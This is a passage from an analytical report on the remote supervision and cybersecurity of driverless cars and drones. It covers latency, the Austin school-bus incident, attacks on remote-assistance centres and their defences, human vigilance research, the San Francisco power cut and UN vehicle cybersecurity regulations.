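Waymo declined to give its ratio of agents to vehicles, but it disclosed that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. Agents respond to one request at a time, so this ratio describes the centre's capacity, not the number of cars each person watches.

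About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. Markey objects that they do not need a US driving licence and that foreign laws may apply to their work. Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, shared some of these concerns and wrote to the Transportation Department asking it to investigate (Office of Rep. Buddy Carter, 2026). Waymo replied to Markey that its agents abroad hold Philippine licences, have clean driving records and learn the road rules of the places they serve. Its US-based Event Response Team handles the most complex work, such as collisions and dealings with the police.

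Tesla gives its staff the most direct control. They can move a car a short distance, lock or unlock its doors, reboot its systems and change its destination. If everything else fails, they can drive it at up to 10 mph, starting from a standstill. Tesla says this helps staff move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to arrive.

Waymo says it does not use remote driving, but one of its tools is similar. With it, an agent can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get from a fast lane onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

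### How far a vehicle travels before a reply arrives

At 30 mph, a car covers 13.4 metres a second. If a message takes 250 milliseconds each way, as it does between Waymo's cars and the Philippines, the car travels

13.4 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 6.7 metres

before a reply can arrive, even if the person answers instantly. For Waymo's US centres the distance is 4 metres, and for May Mobility's worst case it is 13.4 metres. A person who needs 1.5 seconds to react adds another 20 metres to each of these.

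Markey's office argues that every millisecond counts when a car needs guidance in a dangerous situation. It cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what latency is dangerous for remote assistance. The companies reply that the car itself prevents imminent collisions, not their agents. They are right that a faster connection would not make agents suitable for that job, because even with no network delay, the car would travel 20 metres while the person reacted.

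A bigger problem is that the agent's picture of the scene can go out of date. While an agent studies a scene for 10 seconds, a cyclist riding at 6 metres a second travels 60 metres. The agent's advice may therefore be wrong by the time it arrives, so the car has to check the scene again before following it. In one Waymo video, a car delays a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist is about to enter its path.

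Remote driving depends on latency much more, because the person has to see and respond to each change. Tesla gave Markey no latency figure. Assuming 250 milliseconds each way and a reaction time of one second, a car at 10 mph would travel

4.5 × 1.5 ≈ 6.7 metres

before it began to brake for someone the operator had seen. At 2 mph, it would travel 1.3 metres. Tesla says that it verifies the connection's quality before the car accepts commands. Its letter does not include automatic braking among the limits on direct control, although the cars may have it.

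Waymo and Markey also disagree about distance. Waymo notes that its US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency, so the network route matters more than distance. Markey's office points out that the connection to the Philippines is still slower. Both have a point. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 12,000-kilometre route adds at least 60 milliseconds. Distance can therefore explain much of the 100-millisecond difference, but during that extra delay in each direction, a car at 30 mph travels only 1.3 metres.

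### The school bus in Austin

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would not follow unsafe advice, but one documented case contradicts this. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, is examining it as case HWY26FH007. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account.

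At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

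Markey's office asks whether the agent held a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The agent worked in Novi, Michigan, so the case is not evidence against using staff abroad. A delay is also unlikely to explain the error, since the car was stopped in front of a stationary bus. The agent may have seen a poor picture or misread a clear one. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

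The car's behaviour is easier to explain with numbers, though these are assumptions and not Waymo's. Suppose that the car's software puts the probability that the signals are active at 60 percent, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that agents answer such questions correctly 98 percent of the time. After a "No", the odds become

1.5 × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 0.03,

or a probability of about 3 percent. A car that trusted its agents this much would probably drive on.

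But the car should keep waiting behind the bus, because a needless wait does little harm. If that harm is 0.01 on the earlier scale, where passing an active bus is 1, the car should pass only when the probability that the bus is active is below about 1 percent, and here it is 3 percent. The car could also ask a second agent. If the two agents' mistakes were independent, two "No" answers would reduce the probability to about 0.06 percent. Two people looking at the same unclear picture may make the same mistake, though, so the second should get a different camera view or a later image.

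An intruder could also exploit this calculation. The car gives weight to a "No" because agents are usually right. If an intruder is choosing the answers, a "No" provides no evidence about the bus, and the probability should stay at 60 percent. But the car cannot detect from the answer alone that an intruder chose it.

Remote advice was only part of Waymo's school-bus problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed a month before the Austin incident, describes cars that stopped for a bus and then moved off before its signals had ended. Waymo updated the software. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA, the road safety regulator, opened a new inquiry on 9 November 2026 because most of the violations came after the update. Austin's school district counted 19 violations, and schools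 in Atlanta counted six. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports one such incident on 25 March. The public record does not show how many of these cases involved an agent.

### Which bad advice can a car detect?

In Austin, the lane past the bus was apparently clear, so a collision check would have found nothing wrong with the advice. The error was about what the bus's lights meant. The table applies the same distinction to other bad advice.

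| Bad advice | Can the car detect it? |
|---|---|
| A path through a wall or a parked car | Yes, if its sensors work |
| A path that was clear until a cyclist arrived | Yes, if it checks again before moving |
| A speed or place outside its limits | Yes, from limits stored on board |
| An old answer, or one meant for another car | Yes, from the expiry time and car number |
| "The bus's signals are off" | Only if its own software is confident that they are on |
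| "The cones close the left lane", when they close the right | Sometimes, if it detects workers or a barrier |
| A safe route to the wrong street | Only by comparing it with the passenger's request |
| "Wait", again and again | Hardly, because waiting is often right |

A driverless car tends to ask remote supervisors for help interpreting a scene, such as which lane a set of cones has closed. These are the answers it is least able to check, since it would have less reason to ask if its software could reliably interpret the scene. Waymo says its cars sometimes request a second opinion even when they could confidently proceed, and in those cases the car has the best chance of catching a wrong answer.

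Even correct instructions can become dangerous when the car loses sight of the person giving them. One of Waymo's recalls in November 2026 followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and then had its view of the officer temporarily blocked. Hand signals are also a kind of remote command, but they have no signature or expiry time.

Waymo tests every software release to check that its cars refuse unsafe paths. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme in 2025, and Waymo says the audit covered training, cybersecurity and whether the work was assistance or driving. That is more outside scrutiny than the other companies describe for their remote staff. Waymo does not report a trial in which auditors deliberately gave wrong answers to the cars' questions, which would be the most direct test of whether the cars reject them. If a car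 rejected every one of 300 varied wrong answers in simulation, the true acceptance rate for that kind of error would probably be below 1 percent. The test should include questions about buses, cones and hand signals as well as blocked paths.

### Attacks on the remote centre

An intruder in a remote centre, like one in the parcel drone's fleet server, can send false advice with a valid signature. The companies described their defences to Markey, but outsiders have checked few of those descriptions.

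The simplest attack uses stolen credentials. A false login page can capture an agent's password and a code from the agent's phone. Tesla and Waymo say they require a hardware-based second factor, such as a small device that answers a cryptographic challenge. A well-designed device answers only the genuine site, so the false page gets nothing useful. The device offers less protection if malicious software is already running on the agent's computer, because that software can wait for the agent to log in. Waymo therefore allows remote assistance only on computers that it manages and monitors.

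An insider already has a valid login. Tesla's staff cannot connect to a car whenever they like, because software assigns each case to them. Suppose that Waymo assigned requests at random among 70 equally qualified agents, with four requests per 100 rides. The chance that a particular ride would lead to a request reaching one particular agent would be about

0.04 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.0006,

or one in 1,750 rides. A dishonest agent could therefore rarely target a chosen passenger, but could still harm whoever came up next. Motional also keeps its agents from seeing or hearing inside the cabin, so a dishonest agent or a stolen account reveals less about passengers.

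Coercion is harder to prevent, because an agent acting under threat passes every identity check. Critics of overseas centres worry that a foreign government could coerce agents. A criminal could also threaten the family of an agent in Michigan, so moving the jobs to the United States would reduce only part of the risk. The operator can give agents a duress code, which appears to work normally but alerts security staff and limits what the account can do. The operator can also keep the most powerful functions away from ordinary agents. Waymo restricts each account to tasks the agent has passed a test for, and agents cannot alter the system that enforces this.

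If an intruder replaces the live video with a recording of an empty junction, an honest agent will tell the car that the way is clear, and the answer will be properly signed. To prevent this, the car can sign each video frame along with the time, and the agent's console can reject old or altered frames. The answer should include a fingerprint of the frames the agent saw, so that the car can confirm it sent them.

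Signed video doesn't help when the deception is in the street, because the camera accurately records it. A human agent can be better protection than software in these cases. The agent would probably recognise a stop sign with a few stickers on it, and if a laser had created a false wall in the lidar data, the agent would see no wall in the camera picture.

An attacker can also overload the centre. If every request takes 20 seconds, 70 agents can answer 3.5 a second. Should all 3,000 cars ask for help at the same time, clearing the queue would take

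3,000 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 860 seconds,

or more than 14 minutes, and twice as long if half the agents were offline. Waymo can transfer work from a failed centre to another, and Zoox can reduce the number of robotaxis in service when its staff are busy. Cars that can wait safely without an answer are the better defence, because no company can keep enough agents on duty for every car at once.

### Securing the commands

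The parcel drone's signatures, counters and expiry times also suit a robotaxi. May Mobility requires both ends of a connection to prove their identity with certificates, and its system blocks expired or unauthorised commands. A car can also accept advice only in response to its own request, so an intruder has to wait for a request before sending any.

A narrow command set limits the damage further. If an agent can answer only "yes" or "no", an intruder can choose only between two actions that the car's planner has already prepared. If the agent can draw paths for the car, the intruder has far more choice. Commands unrelated to steering need limits too. Tesla's staff, for example, can unlock doors and reboot systems, so an intruder could unlock a car while someone outside it was threatening the passenger.

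The car should enforce these limits itself. If only the agent's console prevents speeds above 10 mph, an intruder can bypass the console and send a command for 40 mph. A limit stored in the car still applies, as long as the intruder cannot change it remotely.

Actions that affect the whole fleet need two people. One employee proposes the change, and another approves it from a separate computer after seeing exactly which cars it affects. If an attacker has a 1 percent chance of controlling any given account, the chance of controlling two particular accounts is 1 in 10,000, but only if the two compromises are independent. They are not independent if the same phishing email fools both employees, or if one employee can reset the other's password.

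Two-person approval takes time, which matters if a dangerous fault requires the fleet to stop quickly. One solution is to let one person stop a single car or a small area, but require two people to stop every car in a city. The operator can also limit how many cars one account can command per minute. At five cars a minute, an intruder using one account would need 10 hours to reach 3,000, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit has to run on a different system from the agents' consoles, or an intruder who controls a console could remove it.

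Logs help staff notice an attack and work out who was responsible. Aurora links each recorded session to the employee's user ID, and May Mobility adds every proposal from its agents to the vehicle's own log. If the car and the centre both keep logs, and a command appears only in the car's, someone may have bypassed the centre or deleted its record. Software can compare the two logs within minutes, whereas waiting for a crash investigation could leave an intruder in the system for months.

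### Does more authority for supervisors help intruders?

A common argument for limiting supervisors' powers is that an intruder would gain every power the supervisors have. But the limits can also cause delays. After the Austin shooting described earlier, the police officer who moved the Waymo car needed about 30 seconds to get in, according to Axios. He then took nearly a minute, while in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automated system and drive to a nearby car park. The whole episode lasted less than three minutes by Waymo's account. That is quick, but even a short delay could matter to somebody waiting for an ambulance.

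Remote driving at 10 mph might have cleared the road sooner. It would also let an intruder move a car, but the speed limit makes this much less dangerous. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so at 10 mph it has one-ninth of the energy it would have at 30 mph, and at 2 mph it has 1/225. But even at 10 mph, a car standing 20 metres from a railway line could reach the tracks in under five seconds, so it also needs a map of places it must not enter and a limit on how far one command can move it. Its brakes should keep working independently of the remote operator.

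With those limits, a supervisor can have useful authority without giving an intruder equally dangerous authority. The argument that giving a supervisor more authority gives an intruder just as much applies fully only when the car obeys commands without checking them, or when one account can command many cars.

Letting a remote supervisor keep a car still is safer than letting them move it, and might have prevented the dragging in the Cruise accident. Waymo told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision, whether or not an operator confirms this. But the NTSB reports that when a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, it stopped in its lane, and an agent called the emergency services and later directed it to the kerb. The child had minor injuries. Waymo's design may include conditions that its letter to Markey leaves out, and the company should explain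 them. An intruder could misuse a "stay still" command to block traffic, so the car should obey it only for a limited time and then ask a different agent.

Taking authority away from remote staff can also move the risk to the roadside. If a police officer can get into a robotaxi and drive it, a thief may pose as an officer to do the same. The agent on the phone then has to decide whether the caller is really an officer, perhaps with gunfire in the background. Calling back through the police control room would help, but add to the three minutes.

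## How well people supervise machines

A secure console helps only if the person using it makes good decisions. The argument that a human supervisor makes an autonomous system safe has five premises:

1. The supervisor notices that something is wrong.
2. They understand what it is.
3. They still have time to act.
4. They have a control that works.
5. What they do is better than what the machine would have done alone.

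All five have to hold in the same incident. Suppose that each holds 90 percent of the time when the ones before it have held. The chance that the supervisor helps is then

0.9^5 ≈ 0.59,

or 59 percent. A person who is fairly reliable at every step would still fail to help in two incidents out of five.

### Vigilance and the death in Tempe

People are poor at watching for rare events. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth showed this in the 1940s by asking people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of these after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

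Improving the machine can make the supervisor's job harder. If a test car needs help once every 10,000 miles and averages 30 mph, its supervisor waits about 333 hours (more than eight working weeks) between interventions, and then may have only a few seconds to react.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at a little over 40 mph, with one employee in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB found that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its self-driving system was in control and relied on the employee to step in, but she was looking down at her phone until about a second before the impact.

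At 43 mph, a car covers about 108 metres in 5.6 seconds. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 55 metres to stop. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The supervisor had a working brake pedal but was not paying enough attention to use it in time. Investigators also criticised Uber, which had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier and did too little to counter complacency.

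Over-reliance makes inattention worse. Hobbs and Li write that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then quickly lose trust when it makes a mistake. An operator may also rely on automation more when overwhelmed with work. A supervisor facing several alarms may therefore check each one less carefully. An attacker could exploit this by causing minor trouble for five drones to draw attention away from a sixth.

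Robotaxi companies avoid much of the vigilance problem because their remote assistants respond when a car requests help instead of watching a quiet road. But the car then has to detect the problem itself. Uber's software did not recognise the danger in time, so it might not have requested help either. Similarly, if a laser attack prevents a car from detecting a pedestrian, the road appears empty to its software and nothing triggers a request.

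### Regaining situation awareness

Situation awareness is knowing what is around the vehicle, what it means and what will probably happen next. Someone who has been doing another task has to rebuild this knowledge before they can act sensibly. In *Buzz Buzz* (2026), an experiment on vibrating cues, participants played the game Fruit Ninja during 16 minutes of simulated automated driving. The researchers measured participants' awareness by pausing the drive, blanking the screen and asking questions about the road.

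Drivers can put their hands on the wheel much faster than they can understand the traffic. *Buzz Buzz* cites earlier research in which drivers needed 7 to 12 seconds to regain situation awareness after a request to take over, and up to 20 seconds to judge the speeds of nearby vehicles. At 30 metres a second, a car travels 210 to 360 metres in 7 to 12 seconds, and 600 metres in 20 seconds.

People also vary widely around the average. In a 2017 simulator study cited in *Buzz Buzz*, Eriksson and Stanton gave 26 drivers non-urgent requests to resume control, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so. A system that allows 8 seconds would give only some of them enough time.

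In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), researchers gave 37 people 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over before the simulated car stopped driving itself. A countdown displayed the time left, and drivers took over by pressing a red button on the steering wheel. Such experiments are useful for comparing warnings, but they make supervision easier than it would be during an attack. The participants knew that requests would come, and the car could display a countdown because the end of automation was known in advance, whereas an intruder would give no such notice.

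These results come from people sitting in a real or simulated driver's seat. A remote operator has more to catch up on, because they have not felt the car brake or seen what led to the problem. Experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) said that the operator receives a notification, connects to the car and assesses the scene before sending any command. In remote driving, the operator must then guide the car back to a safe state and monitor it until they disconnect.

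Human supervisors are much better suited to deciding how a stopped vehicle should continue than to rescuing a moving one. Taking 20 seconds to assess the situation does little harm if the car has stopped somewhere safe, but if it is still moving and needs a person to prevent a collision, the operator will usually be too late.

### Supervising several vehicles

*Introducing ROADS* (2025) examined remote operators who handled requests from automated cars at roadworks. The operators performed best with one request at a time. With four, requests went unattended longest on average, and this time varied most between operators. A company that staffs for the average operator would therefore overload some of its operators.

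The number of vehicles per person is of little use unless we also know how much work each vehicle creates. *Introducing ROADS* suggests that one operator could handle more cars if automation took over the manual parts of the task. An operator who only chooses between two paths can move to the next car sooner than one who has to steer.

A drone experiment at Duke University gives a more exact comparison. Thirty-six people aged 19 to 34 each completed two 18-minute simulated missions, one with three drones and one with six. They had to keep the drones out of hazard areas, count road junctions in the camera picture and investigate warnings of possible attacks. Total damage from the hazard areas averaged 9.6 points with three drones and 31.4 with six. Six drones would take twice as much damage as three even if the operator did equally well, so damage per drone is the fairer measure. It rose from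 3.2 points to 5.2, about 60 percent.

The heavier workload had no significant effect on how well people counted junctions or identified attacks. They seem to have kept up with the tasks that required an answer and neglected the routes, which did not require one. A company that measured only how accurately its staff answered questions could miss this kind of overload.

### Can people detect an attack?

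The Duke experiment was mainly about security. *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea behind it, which is to have a person do the camera cross-check described earlier, comparing the picture with the drone's reported position on the map.

During each mission, simulated spoofing attacks turned some drones 30 to 60 degrees off course. A warning appeared 10 to 20 seconds after a drone turned. Other warnings were false alarms, and participants had to decide which were real. Across both missions, each person faced eight attacks and seven false alarms.

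| | Participant decided "attack" | Participant decided "false alarm" |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 78% | 22% |
| False alarm | 16% | 84% |

This is a good result for people without specialised training. But the warning showed them which drone to check, so the experiment did not test whether they would have noticed an attack without it. The attacks were also abrupt. If an attacker shifted a drone's position slowly, the mismatch would be smaller at first and could be harder to notice, because nearby streets can look alike.

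Real attacks would also be much rarer. Suppose that a detector raises 10,000 warnings, of which only 100 are genuine, and that supervisors perform as well as the Duke participants. They would identify 78 attacks and wrongly treat

0.16 × 9,900 = 1,584

false alarms as attacks. Only about 5 percent of their "attack" decisions would be correct. The supervisors would still be useful, because without them the operator would have to recall all 10,000 drones or ignore the warnings. However, they would miss 22 attacks, and perhaps more once they had learned that nearly every warning was false.

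Participants who took longer to make a decision were right less often. Difficult cases probably take longer and produce more errors, so hurrying would not necessarily help. People with more video game experience did better, which may reflect practice at searching a busy screen or some other difference between the groups.

Elfar and colleagues report that people checking a drone's position most often compared road patterns. The error rate was 15 percent for roads, 20.4 percent for terrain and 19.3 percent for landmarks such as buildings. They then used a computer model to plan routes and choose when a person should check the drone's position. The model chooses routes past places where the check is likely to succeed and limits the operator's workload. Its estimate of the chance of success leaves out the operator's skill and current workload, although the experiment suggests that experience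 matters.

It is less clear what to teach operators. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, modelled operators' strategies and found no significant difference in correct detection between the strategies.

Research on car drivers suggests that they are more likely to step in when a failure is obvious. Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023), in *Under pressure*, exposed 38 people in a driving simulator to two failures while the car drove itself and they did something else. The turn signals silently disappeared from the car's screens in one failure, and a ransomware message appeared in the other. The drivers took over more often after the ransomware message, and in both cases they kept the car less steady in its lane than the automation had. A criminal who wants a ransom has to announce the attack, but someone who wants to cause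 a crash would prefer a silent one. The experiment did not measure how often drivers suspect an attack when there is none, so it gives no false-alarm rate to compare with the Duke result.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation contributed to a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent that they can go, and wait until somebody answers.

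Waymo (2026) described the day to the California Public Utilities Commission. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gave the city's side, including records from the emergency services. Together they provide this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Some signals are already dark, and Waymo's cars have no notable difficulty |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
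| About 3 p.m. | Waymo's own buildings have lost power, and it begins returning cars to its depot |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car on its route delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking the way to a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
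| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo points out that this total includes ordinary traffic delays, not only cars stuck at dark signals. In more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times.

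These figures understate how well the cars crossed the junctions. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo blamed a backlog created by a spike in requests. It had introduced the confirmation checks when its service was much smaller and had not adapted them to the size of the fleet.

The backlog that left cars stuck also affected emergency dispatchers. They called Waymo's hotline for help with stuck cars 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, summarises a hearing at which Waymo said that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on this hotline.

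Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timeline supports him. Waymo knew by about 3 p.m. that the outage had reached its own buildings, but kept carrying passengers for nearly three more hours. That decision is easier to fault in hindsight, because at the time its cars were still coping and suspending the service would have stranded people who needed a ride home.

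The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warns that its staff were too busy to record everything, and that it cannot always separate delays caused by the cars from those caused by the power cut. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city had records of at least four.

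### How a backlog forms

The arithmetic of a remote centre shows how quickly it can become overloaded. Suppose that a fleet has 3,000 cars, that each asks for help once an hour and that an answer takes 30 seconds. The requests take up

3,000 × 30 = 90,000 seconds of work an hour.

Each agent can work 3,600 seconds an hour, so the work occupies 25 agents and leaves 45 of the 70 on duty free. These rates are assumed and are not Waymo's.

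| Requests per car per hour | Total requests per hour | Agents needed | Shortfall with 70 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 25 | None |
| 2.8 | 8,400 | 70 | None, but nobody is free |
| 3 | 9,000 | 75 | 600 requests an hour |
| 6 | 18,000 | 150 | 9,600 requests an hour |

The centre's 70 agents can keep up until each car makes 2.8 requests an hour. Above that rate, the backlog keeps growing. A manager who had seen only normal days could easily believe that 70 agents were more than enough.

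The queue does not grow by 9,600 an hour for long, because a car that is waiting for an answer does not ask another question. At six requests an hour, a car drives for ten minutes between questions. The queue stops growing when only 1,400 cars are moving, since

1,400 × 6 = 8,400 requests an hour,

which is all that the agents can answer. The other 1,600 cars are standing still, most of them for about 11 minutes at a time. The backlog has turned into traffic.

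A blackout in one district can overload a centre that serves the whole country. If 829 of the 3,000 cars are in a blackout and the rest send one request an hour, the 70 agents fall behind when each of the 829 sends more than about 7.5 requests an hour, or one every eight minutes. A car crossing a city centre without power could reach traffic lights much more often than that, though it would not request help at every one. The limit could be lower, because Waymo certifies its agents for particular types of request, and some of the 70 may not be able to answer those about traffic lights.

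Hiring enough agents for the worst day would be expensive, since at least 80 of the 150 would be idle whenever 70 could handle the load. Waymo told the hearing that it can add agents when demand rises and has improved its staffing for major incidents, but it did not say how many it had added. Reducing the number of requests works faster. If each car in this example sent three requests an hour instead of six, the shortfall would drop from 9,600 requests an hour to 600.

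An attacker trying to overload the centre could cause the same kind of surge by creating something that confuses many cars at once.

### Does the person have control, and do they decide better?

Even a supervisor who answers immediately may not be able to move the vehicle. KQED reports that Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department, told the hearing that remote operators sometimes cannot move a stalled car. Firefighters then have to deal with the car, and each step takes somebody away from the fire. According to SFMTA, they first try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company's representative cannot reposition the car, firefighters may get permission to move it themselves.

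A human supervisor's decision can be worse than the machine's. In the Austin case that the NTSB is investigating, the Waymo car waited for the school bus until a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. One case cannot show how often human advice makes the outcome worse. To measure that, a company would have to compare the harm and delay after its cars received advice with what would have resulted if they had acted alone.

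Waymo has made such a judgement about dark signals. Its product director, Chinmay Jain, said the company can now tell its cars about a regional outage, so that they "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). The 7,000 crossings support the change, but agents may have confirmed some of them, so they are not a clean test of the cars alone.

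The change also creates a security risk, because anyone who could falsely mark a district as blacked out could remove a human check from every car there. The cars should accept the message only if it has a valid signature and an expiry time, and should still confirm with their own cameras that each signal is dark. If a car detects a red light in a district marked as blacked out, it should stop and report the contradiction.

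### What supervisors do well

The evidence against human supervision is strongest when supervisors must pay constant attention or react within seconds. People are much more useful when the vehicle can wait and the problem involves something its sensors can't detect or its programming doesn't cover.

People can supply context that a machine lacks. A car may detect a stationary fire engine and a hose across the road but have no information that a second engine is on its way. A person who has spoken to the dispatcher can send the car down another street before it blocks the second engine's route. In the Duke experiment, people similarly used general knowledge of roads and buildings to judge whether a map matched a camera picture.

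Human supervisors also deal with passengers and the emergency services. The NTSB reports that when a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, a remote agent called the emergency services. Waymo's support staff contact passengers when the software detects that a trip has been interrupted. A frightened passenger may need someone to explain whether it is safe to get out, which depends on what is happening outside the car. Software can place the call, but a police officer at a crime scene will probably want a person who can answer questions and take responsibility for the answers.

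Supervisors can also notice patterns across a fleet. One car that reports an unlit traffic light might have a dirty camera. If 50 cars within a mile report unlit traffic lights in ten minutes, a power cut is much more likely. If 50 cars report different positions at the same junction, somebody may be transmitting false satellite signals. Software is good at counting these reports, while a person can phone the electricity company or send someone to look for a transmitter.

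The power cut shows that this advantage depends on how the company organises its staff. An agent helping one car at a time could see a dark traffic signal without knowing how many colleagues were looking at others. Someone else has to watch the total and have the authority to suspend the service. Waymo says it has incident managers on duty at all hours and can call on more than 100 specialists.

### Design changes and the evidence for them

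Experiments support giving supervisors less to do at once. The roadworks results favour one request at a time, with automation handling the manual work. The centre's software can hold the next request until the agent has finished, and put urgent requests first so that a car blocking an ambulance does not wait behind 200 safely positioned cars that need help with dark traffic signals.

The Duke results support giving supervisors a specific warning and an independent source of evidence. An alert that reads only "possible attack" leaves the supervisor to search for the cause. It would be better to show the drone's reported position beside its camera picture, so the supervisor can compare them immediately. In the experiment, people with both a warning and the camera picture could usually tell an attack from a false alarm. However, there was no group without the camera, so the experiment does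 not measure how much the picture improved detection.

Vibration might help a supervisor whose eyes are busy. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), researchers trained people to recognise vibration patterns, then asked them to report the number, position and order of up to three cars or drones approaching their own vehicle. Participants received visual cues, vibration or both, and could take as long as they liked. They were expecting hazards and had no other vehicle to supervise, so the test can show whether people understand the cues, but not whether the cues would alert someone who has stopped paying attention.

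Waymo's changes since the power cut directly address the cause of the backlog. Besides the outage messages, Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals. The example above suggests this could help a great deal, because staff could act while the queue was still short. But the company has not published results from a comparable blackout. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that the holiday gridlock of July 2026 followed a firework display, so that incident does not show whether the fix for dark signals works.

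San Francisco's emergency services want to rely less on phone calls. They already send companies messages listing areas to avoid, and they asked Waymo to connect these directly to its software. During the December fire, the city sent two such messages within five minutes, yet a Waymo car still blocked a fire engine. With a direct connection, nobody would have to read and forward each message. But anyone who could forge a message could also clear robotaxis from a street, so the messages would need the same signatures and time limits as other remote commands. At the March hearing, Waymo would not commit to making the connection.

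Companies could also test supervisors during normal work by adding to their queues an occasional question with a known answer, such as one about a recorded school bus with its lights flashing. If a supervisor got four of 200 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 2 percent. The test questions would have to look like real ones, and their answers must never reach a car on the road. Some should arrive during a simulated surge, because a supervisor who is accurate on a quiet morning may make more mistakes when 1,600 cars are waiting.

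## What the law requires and who answers for harm

Companies can improve their supervision voluntarily, but the law determines what they must do and who pays when someone is hurt. Lawmakers have tried four approaches to securing driverless vehicles, each with a different weakness.

| What the law demands | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A managed process | UN cybersecurity rules for car makers | Good paperwork for a weak product |
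| A technical property | US standards for brakes and mirrors | Threats that nobody foresaw when writing the standard |
| A qualified person | Licences or training for remote staff | A qualified person who has a false picture or too little time |
| No banned suppliers | US rules on Chinese and Russian car software | Ordinary mistakes by permitted suppliers |

### UN rules on car cybersecurity and software updates

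Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to meet UN Regulation 155. The current text is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts international talks on vehicle rules. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cyber security management system, and a separate approval for each type of vehicle. The system must cover each type from development through production and until the last vehicle leaves the road. The approval authority checks the manufacturer's risk assessment and tests a vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. The manufacturer must then report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work.

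The risk assessment must consider a list of threats that includes most of the attacks described earlier: staff who abuse their access, intruders in the company's servers, forged satellite messages, replayed commands, stolen keys and compromised parts. Altered traffic signs are a harder case because the regulation defines cyber security as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and stickers on a stop sign do not alter any of the car's components.

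The regulation is also vague about speed. A manufacturer has to deal with serious vulnerabilities "within a reasonable timeframe", with no number of days. Suppose that an attacker has a 1 percent chance of exploiting a known flaw on any given day. The chance of an attack before the repair is

1 − 0.99^14 ≈ 13 percent

if the repair takes two weeks, and about 60 percent if it takes 90 days. Two companies could both call their timing reasonable and leave their passengers with very different risks.

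A companion rule, Regulation 156, covers software updates. Manufacturers must protect updates from tampering and ensure that a failed update leaves the car with its previous software or in a safe state. Engineers have to reconcile restoring previous software with the block on old versions described earlier.

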